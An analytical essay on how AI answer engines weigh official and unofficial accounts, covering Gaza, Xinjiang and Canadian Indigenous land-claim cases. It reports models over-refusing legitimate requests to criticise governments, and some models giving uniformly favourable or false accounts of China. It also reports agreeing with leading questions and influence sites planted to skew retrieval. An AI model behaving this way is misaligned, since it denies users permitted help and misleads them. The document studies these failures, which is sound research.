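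By July 2026, the Quincy Institute's *Israel is paying millions to train AI chatbots* (2026) put the contract's value at $46.5 million and reported that most of the sites drew only a few hundred visitors a month. One site casts doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl whom Israeli forces killed in Gaza in 2024. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* describes another campaign, involving an organisation called the Hanover Institute. A copy of the institute's homepage had appeared on the website of Res, a company that helps clients appear in AI answers.

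This spending doesn't prove that the sites change many answers. Gaza is one of the most heavily covered subjects in the world, so on broad questions the sites compete with thousands of other pages. They have a better chance on narrow questions, such as a point about military cooperation that few others have addressed. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, research agents often accepted a false conclusion after reading a single document when no comparable source contradicted it.

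US law requires foreign agents to label the material they distribute with the name of the government behind it. A reader who visits one of the sites should therefore see a notice, but an engine that retrieves two paragraphs from the middle of a page may not pass it to the model. The answer would then cite what looks like an independent policy website, and an auditor might count it as one. Auditors can correct for this more easily than with the Pravda network, because registered agents must also file copies of their material with the Justice Department. Auditors could check an engine's citations against those filings.

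## Criticism of governments and questions of rights

Governments benefit when an AI system repeats their account of events, but some would also welcome one that declined to help their critics. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked for this reluctance in ten commercial models from six developers. The Board is a panel of outside experts that rules on what Meta should allow on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through a trust that Meta doesn't control, and one of the ten models was Meta's.

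### Flyers, limericks and yes-or-no questions

The Board asked the models to criticise those in power in a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. It also asked for yes-or-no answers on whether someone in power had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them, and whether the user should support them. Two further prompts asked for a defence of violence or a violent limerick, and the models refused these more than 90% of the time. The targets in each country were a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole.

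The Board called Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey restrictive. All five have laws against criticising those in power and actively enforce them, and the non-profit Freedom House rates all five "not free". The Board called the other five countries permissive. These were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which either have no such laws or show little sign of enforcing them. The Board picked the ten countries by hand, so its results describe them better than they describe repressive and free countries in general.

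The requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. Australia wasn't one of the ten countries, so any trace of restrictive laws in the answers would suggest those laws were affecting people abroad. The Board sent the requests directly to the models in March 2026, bypassing the chatbots most people use. Developers have since released newer models.

### Refusals by model

The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries and 14% of those about permissive ones. A flyer that praised its target, or a limerick with nothing negative in it, counted as a refusal. The averages hide large differences:

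| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both Gemini models, so a single company policy on foreign laws can't explain why one refused 30% of the restrictive requests and the other refused none. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. That estimate has a very wide margin of error, from about 3 to 27, and comes from a small sample of ten countries.

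Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It protects free speech, yet its refusal rate was the fifth highest, and higher than that of one restrictive country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the Board's "Claude Sonnet 4") refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive countries. Taiwan's own laws can't explain this. The model may have learned that Taiwanese politics is a delicate subject, perhaps because Beijing treats it as one.

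### Opinions of the same governments

The models mostly did not speak well of repressive governments, which suggests that sympathy for those governments did not cause their refusals. They declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries, but when they gave one, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government than a restrictive one. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting any of the restrictive governments, and its reasoning nearly always mentioned human rights.

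The answers about protest showed the opposite pattern, with models more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest when the government was restrictive. The Oversight Board classed such answers as favourable to the government, but that label is misleading for many of them, because warning someone that protest is dangerous isn't the same as supporting the government. Of the 232 answers against protesting in restrictive countries, 133 (57%) came with reasoning that mentioned "risk", compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive countries. Still, the prompt asked whether there were good reasons to protest, not whether protesting was safe, and a flat "no" would leave the reader thinking that the protesters had no case.

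The two DeepSeek models favoured a government more clearly. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about China were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's. Both models also seldom declined to give an opinion, so they influenced the combined results more than the Claude models, which declined more often.

### Deference, legal caution or concern for the user

A model might refuse to write the flyer because its training taught it to treat some governments as beyond criticism (learned deference). It might be avoiding text that is illegal somewhere, whoever asks for it (legal caution). Or it might be trying to keep the user out of prison (concern for the user). In Thailand, where people go to prison for insulting the king, all three would produce the same refusal. An experimenter could separate them by describing situations in which only one gives much reason to refuse:

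| Explanation | Situation to describe to the model |
|---|---|
| Learned deference | The user lives abroad and will hand out the flyer there, legally and safely |
| Legal caution | Criticism is a crime on paper, but nobody has faced charges for a century |
| Concern for the user | Criticism is legal, but gangs attack protesters |

The last two would work best with invented countries, about which a model can't have learned any deference.

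The Board's flyer prompt doesn't allow these distinctions, because it begins "There is a protest in" and then names the country. A model could reasonably assume that the user was in that country, and it probably had no access to the Australian internet address. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) repeats the Board's example of a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to protest against events in China and may get less help. This is plausible, but the Board never tested it. The limerick prompt is better evidence of an effect abroad, because it doesn't mention a protest or suggest where the user is. Most of the models refused limericks less often than flyers, which is consistent with concern for the user but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

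The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, and results from two models support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write four of five flyers against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, once explaining that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting royalty in almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian kings, but it wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, although Turkey also enforces insult laws.

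The Board doesn't claim to know the cause. Writing as a Board member in *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor says that poor checking by developers could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. Osmonbekov (2026) sought comment from the companies for *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*. Meta declined, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't reply.

An experiment with newer models removes some of the ambiguity. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write social media posts supporting 50 well-founded criticisms of China, such as its mass detention of Uyghurs, and 50 uncontroversial political claims. Nothing in the requests placed the user in China. Claude Opus 5 supported the criticisms 83% of the time and the uncontroversial claims 70% of the time, so its caution about politics did not protect China in particular. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models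 supported the criticisms less often than the uncontroversial claims, by 14 to 18 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash supported the uncontroversial claims 96% of the time but the criticisms only 18% of the time, while the rates for GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, were 99% and 92%. A filter outside the Chinese model Kimi K3 blocked 55 of 200 prompts about China. The filter looks like a company's legal caution, and retraining the model wouldn't remove it.

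### What a refused flyer leaves open

These results don't show whose facts an answer engine would report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for flyers against Xi Jinping, yet only one of its 31 opinions about China was favourable. Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five, but its reasoning about China's Communist Party listed human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet. Either model might have given a good answer if asked what had happened in Xinjiang.

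Willingness to write criticism is just as poor a guide. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, the small Ministral models from the French company Mistral simply wrote what the user asked for, supporting at least 94% of the criticisms of China but also about 90% of the claims taken from Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence campaigns.

### Two official accounts of Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in western China, is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. China's government describes the facilities it opened there as vocational centres that taught language, law and job skills to people drawn to extremism, and says that everyone had graduated by the end of 2019. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China had detained Uyghurs and other Muslims arbitrarily and on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, and that allegations of torture were credible. It wrote that the detentions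 "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

China acknowledges that the centres in Xinjiang existed but denies that they were places of arbitrary detention, despite strong evidence that people could not leave. The number of detainees is uncertain, and the UN human rights office could not confirm outside estimates of a million or more. Governments also disagree about what to call the policy. The US called it genocide in 2021, but the UN office did not adopt that term.

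A preference for official sources doesn't determine which account an engine uses when official sources disagree. The UN human rights office published China's long rebuttal on its website alongside its assessment of Xinjiang, so an audit that counted UN citations by web address would wrongly include the rebuttal. In October 2022, about five weeks after the assessment came out, the UN Human Rights Council, whose members are governments, voted 19 to 17 against debating it. An engine could report that vote accurately and still leave the impression that the UN had rejected the findings.

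### Factual answers about Uyghurs

There seems to be no published audit that scores answer engines against the UN assessment. The closest is the American Security Project's *Evidence of CCP Censorship, Propaganda in U.S. LLM Responses*, a 2025 test of five chatbots. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, when asked in Chinese whether the Communist Party oppresses the Uyghurs, Microsoft's Copilot answered that there were "different views in the international community". Both Copilot and DeepSeek linked China's actions to security and social stability, and directed users to Chinese state websites. The English answers differed significantly. Copilot's statement about differing views is true, and might be an adequate answer to whether to use the word "genocide", but it is false balance if the question is whether detentions took place.

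Chinese chatbots can go further. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that, in tests by Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, Alibaba's Qwen dismissed reports of "concentration camps" as "baseless speculation". *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 usually produced falsehoods about Uyghurs but occasionally answered truthfully, so Qwen models do contain more accurate information.

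Wording may affect which version of a fact a model favours. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model that had not yet been trained as a chatbot. The model favoured the true version of eight out of nine neutrally worded facts, including the detention of large numbers of Uyghurs, but only one of five provocatively worded facts. The two groups contained different facts, so wording may not fully explain the gap.

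An answer that mentions the abuses can still favour the government by putting its account first. In an example from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a model asked about Uyghurs began with China's investment in roads and schools, then discussed terrorism, and only then reported allegations of mass detention, followed by China's denial. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity, the answer put detention and surveillance near the start. This is only one pair of answers, but it is direct evidence that something learned in training can determine which account comes first.

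Chinese models could learn to refuse political questions from text on the Chinese internet or from their developers' efforts to obey China's AI rules. Pan and Xu (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, using 145 questions about Chinese politics, some based on Human Rights Watch reports. When asked in Chinese, four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the questions, while models from elsewhere refused less than 3%. If Chinese text were the main cause, asking in English should have removed most of the gap, but language mattered much less than the model's country of origin. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering questions in general.

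Pan and Xu also found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed every key fact, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models they scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese weapons scientist. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the difference. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that, when asked about politically sensitive topics in other countries, Kimi switched to the Chinese Communist Party's messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Those answers did nothing to protect a user or comply with the laws of the country in question, so the most likely explanation seems to be that the models learned to respond this way in training.

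China also defends its policy as a necessary response to terrorism, which raises the question of when a state may limit people's rights. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,152 invented dilemmas. The models endorsed limits on rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian, and changes to the prompt easily shifted their answers. An engine could therefore report the detentions correctly in two languages but judge them more leniently in one than in the other.

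An audit of Xinjiang answers should score separately whether an answer reports the detentions, whether it attributes the estimates, and whether it explains who uses which label. It should also record how the answer treats witnesses. The UN office interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been held or had worked in the facilities. Former detainees had been giving journalists and researchers similar accounts for years before the UN published its assessment in August 2022, and an engine that waited for the UN's endorsement would have presented those accounts as unproven allegations until then. Uyghurs abroad have also criticised the engines. Rahima Mahmut, who fled China, told Butler in *China's new AI app DeepSeek is trying to erase our genocide* that Beijing was using AI "to mislead the public".

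## Indigenous land claims and the theory of testimonial injustice

An answer engine that relies on a group of witnesses only after an official body endorses them is, in effect, setting how much weight their testimony gets. Canadian judges have had to decide this openly in lawsuits between governments with archives and Indigenous nations whose histories were kept orally.

### The chiefs' evidence in Delgamuukw

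In 1984, hereditary chiefs of the Gitxsan and the Wet'suwet'en, two neighbouring peoples in north-western British Columbia, sued the province. They claimed ownership of about 58,000 square kilometres of land and the right to govern it. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), which ended the case, describes the oral evidence they offered. Each Gitxsan House, a kin group that people belong to through their mothers, has an *adaawk*, a formal history of its ancestors and territory. The Wet'suwet'en have the *kungax*, a song or performance that ties a chief to the land. People perform both at feasts, where anyone who doubts a detail can object. Witnesses also described how their own families had used the land, and chiefs filed sworn statements about the boundaries of each House's territory.

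The trial judge, Allan McEachern, admitted the adaawk and kungax as evidence because there was no other way to prove the two nations' history, but he gave them no independent weight. He held that they could sometimes confirm other evidence that people had lived in the area, but not prove who had owned or used a particular place. He objected that they were not "literally true", mixed fact with belief, could be verified by too few people, and lacked detail about specific lands. He accepted the family recollections, but only as proof of land use over the past hundred years or so. He refused to admit what dead relatives had said about boundaries, partly because the chiefs' families had been discussing land claims for years and might not be objective.

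McEachern trusted documents much more. In *Judging History*, the historian Robin Fisher (1992) quotes him as accepting "just about everything" that historians put before him, because he thought they mainly collected records that "largely spoke for themselves". He considered anthropologists who had lived among the plaintiffs too close to them to be reliable.

Fisher argues that a document means little until one knows who wrote it, for whom and why, and he criticises McEachern for stringing together excerpts taken out of context. For example, the judge quoted at length the view of George Gipps, a colonial governor, that native peoples had only a limited right to occupy their land. He did not mention that the British minister responsible for the colonies had rejected this view as a basis for policy.

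In March 1991, McEachern dismissed the claims to own and govern the territory. He left the two nations with a right to use vacant public land, subject to the province's general law.

### Equal footing and its limits

The Supreme Court overturned the trial judge's findings of fact in 1997. It pointed out that his objections applied, more or less, to every oral history, so his reasoning implied that none could ever count as independent evidence. It ruled that courts must adapt the rules of evidence to put oral histories "on an equal footing" with historical documents. It also criticised his reasoning about the boundary statements, because a community keeps an oral history alive by discussing it, yet under that reasoning a court could call the history suspect if the community discussed it too much before a lawsuit.

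The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly because the claim had changed form during the appeals. It did not find that the chiefs' account was true or that they owned the land, and it noted that the next judge might reach some or all of McEachern's conclusions. It also let his rejection of two anthropologists stand, because appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility.

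Four years later, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Mitchell v. M.N.R.* (2001) set limits on the principle. Michael Mitchell, a Mohawk grand chief, had crossed from the United States in 1988 with goods including blankets, bibles, food and a washing machine, and claimed an ancestral right to bring them in duty-free. The Court ruled that oral history is admissible if it is useful and reasonably reliable, and warned judges not to reject it merely for containing myth or lacking precise detail. But it also said that equal footing meant "equal and due treatment", and that judges should not strain the evidence to support more than it reasonably could.

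Mitchell lost, although the Court accepted him as a credible witness. The evidence showed that Mohawks traded and sometimes travelled north across the St Lawrence River, but almost none of it showed that they had traded there before Europeans arrived. The lower courts had also read too much into written evidence. One relied on a historian's book about Great Lakes copper, but according to the book, the copper reached the Mohawks along an east-west route. The Court was therefore as strict with published history as with oral history.

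Lower courts have often used *Mitchell* against oral history. *The Challenges of Indigenous Oral History Since Mitchell* (Potamianos, 2021) examined six trial-level decisions that cited the ruling's main cautionary paragraph, which warns against giving oral history too much weight. Four of them used the paragraph to exclude such evidence. Potamianos chose the six from more than 200 decisions that cite *Mitchell* because they cited that paragraph, so the count can't show how often Canadian courts exclude oral history in general.

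A more recent case went better for the claimants. In August 2025, British Columbia's Supreme Court recognised the Cowichan Nation's title to land in Richmond, near Vancouver. Seaman's *The Cowichan decision confirms Aboriginal title in an urban area* reports that the trial took 513 days. Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Title* explains that the judge accepted that oral history can have independent weight. The law firm Mandell Pinder reports that she gave undisputed oral history as much weight as undisputed documents. Where the parties disagreed about an oral history, she gave it more weight if written records supported it.

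One of those parties was another Indigenous nation, the Musqueam. According to Musqueam oral history, the Cowichan could use that part of the Fraser River only because of kinship with the Musqueam and their neighbours. *Admissibility of Oral History Evidence* (Sharvit and Wilson, 2026) reports that the Cowichan objected to the Musqueam evidence and that the hearing on those objections alone took 24 days. An answer engine that tried to add "the Indigenous account" of this dispute would have to choose between two accounts or report both.

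### How a retrieval system could repeat the error

An answer engine could repeat much of McEachern's reasoning without anyone intending it to. This inference is based on how retrieval and ranking work, not on an audit of answers about land claims.

| McEachern's objection | What could have the same effect in an engine |
|---|---|
| Too few people could verify the histories | Few websites link to the nation's page |
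| The histories lacked detail about specific lands | A passage scores low because it never names the place in the question |
| They mixed fact with belief | The model treats the passage as folklore |
| The families had a stake in the claim | The model treats the nation's website as advocacy, but not the province's |

The preference for government labels over private individuals that Schuster and colleagues measured would add to these effects.

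An engine could also admit evidence and then give it no weight, as McEachern did. It might cite an Indigenous nation's website to describe a feast but rely on a ministry's website to say who used the land. Both sites would appear among the citations, so an audit that only counted citations would find the answer balanced.

Fisher complained that cutting and pasting documents gives all the pieces equal weight. His complaint applies even more directly to answer engines, which routinely divide documents into passages. A governor's opinion could reach the model without the page on which his superiors rejected it.

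Many oral histories will not be in the search index. An adaawk belongs to a House, which may not want it on the open web, so a developer can't fix the omission just by collecting more pages. An engine may find the chiefs' evidence mainly through other people's descriptions of it, including McEachern's.

His findings are easy to find and quote. *Native Land Claims in British Columbia* (McEachern, 1991), a page on a Canadian history website, reproduces his summary in short numbered paragraphs. In one, he writes that before the fur trade, "there was no reason for them to travel far from their villages" to trap animals. The page doesn't mention that the Supreme Court later set his findings aside. An engine that used this passage would be relying on an official source that a higher court had overruled.

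But a preference for authority could also help here. The 1997 ruling comes from a higher court, and lawyers and scholars often cite it, so an engine that ranked sources by authority might well put it first. A simple test would be to ask an engine whether the Gitxsan used land far from their villages before Europeans arrived, and check whether the answer presents the 1991 findings as fact.

### Testimonial injustice and credibility excess

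The philosopher Miranda Fricker named testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A speaker suffers it when a hearer gives them less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. Underrating a speaker through an honest mistake does not count under her definition. Her main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves a Black defendant despite strong evidence that he is innocent.

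McEachern's judgment is a less clear case. Lawyers distrust second-hand statements for reasons that have nothing to do with race, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker. But *Her Majesty's Loyal Anthropologist* quotes McEachern as writing that the plaintiffs' "Indianness" seemed to pervade everything they did. Mandell Pinder recalls that he used Thomas Hobbes's phrase "nasty, brutish, and short" to describe Indigenous life before Europeans arrived. Prejudice probably played some part, but the Supreme Court didn't have to decide whether it did, because it could identify the error from his reasoning alone.

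Fricker also described hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make an experience understood because society lacks the concepts for it. *Delgamuukw v. the Queen. Chronicles of judicial hearing* examines a similar moment in the trial. When someone sang in court as part of the evidence, McEachern approached the song as a kind of music. The court lacked the Gitxsan concept of a song that records a right to land. A model could make the same mistake by classifying such a song as culture when someone asks who owns the land.

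José Medina argued in 2011 that Fricker had paid too little attention to credibility excess, which means believing someone more than they deserve. Because hearers judge speakers partly by comparison, he argued, too much trust in one can put another at a disadvantage. The jury in the novel doubts Robinson and also believes his white accusers too readily. In Fisher's account of *Delgamuukw*, McEachern similarly gave the benefit of every doubt to Joseph Trutch, the colonial official who drastically cut the size of reserves. Trutch, like the chiefs' great-grandparents, was dead and could not be cross-examined.

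In 2011, Kristie Dotson distinguished two ways of silencing people. In testimonial quieting, an audience doesn't recognise a speaker as someone with knowledge. In testimonial smothering, a speaker holds back because the audience seems unable or unwilling to understand. An engine could quiet a speaker by ranking their page too low to use. Smothering is harder to detect because it leaves no page to rank. A House that keeps its adaawk offline may have lost faith in outsiders, or may simply be exercising its right to decide who hears the adaawk.

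Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) extend these ideas to language models in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*. They describe "amplified testimonial injustice", in which a model learns prejudiced views from its training data and repeats them to a huge audience. Their account combines Fricker's credibility deficit with Medina's credibility excess, because the harm also requires people to trust the model more than the person it discredits.

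One of their examples is a ChatGPT text defending China's treatment of Uyghurs, which is weak evidence because the user had asked for propaganda. Their example about airstrikes is closer to an ordinary question. It comes from a study in which Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular strikes. For a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, the model gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. The question didn't ask the model to take a side, but speakers of the two languages would have been left with different ideas of whose count to believe.

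### Whether an answer engine can be prejudiced

Testimonial injustice needs a hearer, and it isn't obvious who that is when an engine answers a question. The reader may never learn that the villagers' association gave a different account, and in that case can't disbelieve it. The developers chose how the system ranks pages, but they probably never read the association's statement. The model processes both accounts and gives one more weight, so its role is closest to a hearer's. It is much less clear whether the model can hold a prejudice, in the sense of an attitude that resists evidence.

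Even if the model counts as a hearer, a critic could object that ranking by type of source is not prejudice about identity. A rule that puts court records above personal websites treats a Gitxsan elder and a retired English postman alike. If the rule produces a wrong answer about the elder's land, the engine has made a mistake, which Fricker distinguishes from an injustice. Calling every such mistake an injustice would also make the term useless for identifying real bigotry.

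In a 2012 reply, Elizabeth Anderson argued that a whole system can be unjust even when each person in it behaves innocently. People often use markers such as education or standard grammar to judge whom to believe, and those markers may be fairly accurate. But if a society has unjustly kept some groups out of good schools, everyone who relies on education as a marker will pass on that injustice, whether or not they are prejudiced.

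Her argument fits the Canadian case well. Canada banned the potlatch, the ceremonial feast of the Pacific coast peoples, from 1885 to 1951. From 1927 to 1951, it also banned raising money for a land claim without official permission. The government thus suppressed both the gatherings at which people verified their histories and the lawsuits that would have recorded those histories in writing. An engine that ranks well-documented accounts higher would favour the government partly because of those laws, even if the engine had no bias for or against Indigenous people.

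Anderson's reply supports looking harder for other evidence and finding other ways to verify it, but it doesn't support believing a claim because the claimant has suffered injustice, which would go further than *Mitchell* allows. Almost every useful sign of reliability is unequally distributed, and a sign can be unfair and still be informative. A missing document may be the government's fault, but we can't infer from that alone what the document would have shown.

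An experiment could help distinguish Fricker's kind of injustice from Anderson's. Researchers could give a model the same first-hand account of who fished on a river in the 1950s, changing only whether it is attributed to a Gitxsan resident or a resident of Scottish descent. If the model gave the account less weight when it was attributed to the Gitxsan resident, that would suggest identity prejudice. If it treated the two residents equally but gave both less weight than a ministry, the prejudice explanation would be weaker and Anderson's would still apply.

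### The case for relying on institutions

Giving every type of source equal weight would be unfair to unofficial witnesses, because the engine would mostly favour whoever published the most pages, including governments that run networks of fake news sites. The engine can't visit the village or question anyone, so it needs some way to assess which accounts are reliable.

In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined the similar problem of how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, how qualified people rate each expert, whether each has interests or biases, and how often each has been right before. A layperson can check at least some of these without understanding the subject, and institutions often do well on several of them.

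Institutions keep records, many of them from before a dispute began, when nobody had a reason to slant them for a later court case. Their officials can lose their jobs or face questions under oath, and institutions often have procedures for correcting mistakes. *Delgamuukw* supports this defence, because McEachern had to publish his reasons, historians could criticise them, and a higher court could overturn his decision. A false claim on an anonymous website may never get that kind of scrutiny.

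Distrusting institutions can also harm the people those institutions have treated badly. Kay and colleagues note that a marginalised group may reject good medical advice because the group has reason to distrust the institution that gives it. They also discuss Flint, Michigan, where city officials dismissed residents' complaints about foul tap water until academic researchers found dangerous levels of lead. University laboratories, which are also institutional sources, proved the residents right.

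The Flint case shows why this defence can't support a general preference for official sources. The defence supports trusting a source that keeps records, answers for its mistakes and corrects them, and a government may do all three on one subject but not on another. Some unofficial sources also do these things. At a Gitxsan feast, a chief preserves a record by performing it in public, and guests can object, though they are fewer and more closely connected than the readers of a published judgment. Correction can also come too late to help. An engine that answered a question about the Gitxsan in 1994 would have relied on findings that stood for only three more years.

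Goldman's fourth kind of evidence, evidence of interests and biases, is the most important when a government is a party to the dispute. Probability theory can show how much difference this evidence makes.

### How much an interested source should change one's mind

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the families in the reservoir village agreed to leave. A neutral agency then states that they did. If such a claim is true, this agency asserts it 90% of the time, and if the claim is false, it asserts it 10% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the claim is true, now that the agency has asserted it:

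probability = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 90%

Of 200 such claims, half of them true, the agency would assert 90 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones, so 90 of its 100 assertions would be correct.

Now suppose the statement comes from the ministry that cleared the village. The ministry wants people to believe the claim whether or not it is true, so it would assert the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. In 200 cases, half of them true, the ministry would assert 95 true claims and 80 false ones, so about 54% of its assertions (95 out of 175) would be true.

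| | Neutral agency | Interested ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts the claim if it is true | 90% | 95% |
| Asserts the claim if it is false | 10% | 80% |
| Probability of truth after an assertion | 90% | 54% |
| Probability of truth after silence | 10% | 20% |

The ministry asserts more of the true claims than the neutral agency does, so a test that checked only whether a source reports true facts would rate the ministry higher. But the ministry is nearly as likely to assert a claim that is false. Its silence is stronger evidence than its assertion, since silence lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 20%, while assertion raises it by only about four points.

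These rates are invented, and nobody knows the exact rates for a real ministry. Researchers could estimate those from past disputes in which the ministry had a similar stake and archives or investigations later settled the facts.

Goldman argued that experts who simply repeat a leader's views add no evidence if they would have agreed whether or not the leader was right. Likewise, if four newspapers reprint the ministry's claim without checking it, the probability should stay at 54%. An engine that counted all five texts as independent statements from sources with an equal stake would raise it to 70%.

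The villagers' association also has an interest. Suppose that when the families did not agree to leave, it denies that they agreed 95% of the time, and that when they did agree, it still denies it 80% of the time. If the ministry and the association decide independently what to say, their statements cancel out, and the reader should return to 50%. Treating the two accounts as equally likely would not be false balance, because in this example no other evidence favours either side.

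If an engine instead discounted the association for its interest but treated the ministry as neutral, it would calculate an 88% probability that the families agreed. The association would receive the credibility it deserved, so there would be no credibility deficit of the kind Fricker described. The whole error would come from giving the ministry too much credibility, which is the excess Medina warned about.

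## Ways to show dissenting accounts, and their costs

If an answer gives no sign that anyone disagrees with a ministry, readers can't take the ministry's interest in the dispute into account. Engines could show the disagreement in several ways, but all of them take up space and could give a weak or dishonest account more prominence than it deserves.

### How often answers give only one side

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 debate questions to nine search products, including versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. A language model split each answer into statements and marked each statement as supporting the view the question implied, opposing it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against. In August 2025, Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to over 83% of the questions. Among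 the "deep research" modes, which search for longer and write reports, the rate ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Copilot.

One opposing statement is enough to pass, so longer answers have more chances to include one. Across all the study's questions, GPT-5's reports averaged about 124 relevant statements and Copilot's about five, which may explain much of the gap. The length of GPT-5's reports also makes its result more striking, because over half of its reports on debate questions contained no opposing statement.

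The missing side wasn't necessarily the unofficial one. The questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" In one example, GPT-5 argued the opposite side when the researchers reversed the question, so it was agreeing with the user rather than deferring to a government. The measure also doesn't account for the evidence, so a good answer about a settled fact could count as one-sided.

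Newer models still tend to leave out disagreement between sources. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models, including GPT-5.4 mini, documents that disagreed about 100 contentious questions, and asked for a three-paragraph report on each subject. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in the reports were supported by some of the documents and contradicted by others.

Searching may also make answers sound more certain. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 11,000 real queries. Tentative words such as "maybe" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o mini's answers from memory, 1.5% of its answers with search, and 1.0% of Google's AI Overviews. Words expressing certainty also fell, from 1.0% to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in AI Overviews, although the researchers describe confident language as preserved. Part of the drop in tentative words is therefore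 probably due to a terser style.

An answer engine can find a first-hand account and still omit it or rewrite it impersonally. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, which draws only on Reddit discussions. It favoured comments that were already prominent, and formal or directive writing over personal experience. It then removed much of the first-person language from the comments it used. An engine could treat a villager's "soldiers came to my door" the same way, even without a competing official source.

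### Choosing pages that differ from one another

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) is an old method for stopping near-copies from filling a list of results. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed choosing documents one at a time by this rule:

MMR = arg max over D in R∖S of [λ × Sim₁(D, Q) − (1 − λ) × max over D′ in S of Sim₂(D, D′)]

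Q is the question, R is the set of documents the search found, and S is the set already chosen. Sim₁ measures how relevant a document is to the question, and Sim₂ measures how similar two documents are. The rule scores each remaining document by its relevance, minus a penalty for its similarity to the closest document already chosen, and picks the one with the highest score. λ sets the balance between relevance and novelty, from 0 (only novelty counts) to 1 (only relevance counts).

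Suppose an engine has room for two pages about why the villagers left. It chooses the ministry's statement first, with a relevance of 0.90. Two pages remain, and λ is 0.7:

| Page | Relevance | Similarity to the ministry's statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional government's near-copy | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.31 |
| Villagers' association | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.37 |

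Ranking by relevance alone would put the regional government second, but MMR puts the association second whenever λ is below about 0.79.

The method measures differences in text, though, not disagreement between claims. If the association quoted the ministry at length to rebut it, its similarity might rise to 0.80, which would lower its score to 0.25, below the near-copy's. A page about fishing in the reservoir, with a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.10, would score 0.39 and rank above both. MMR also can't add a page the search didn't find.

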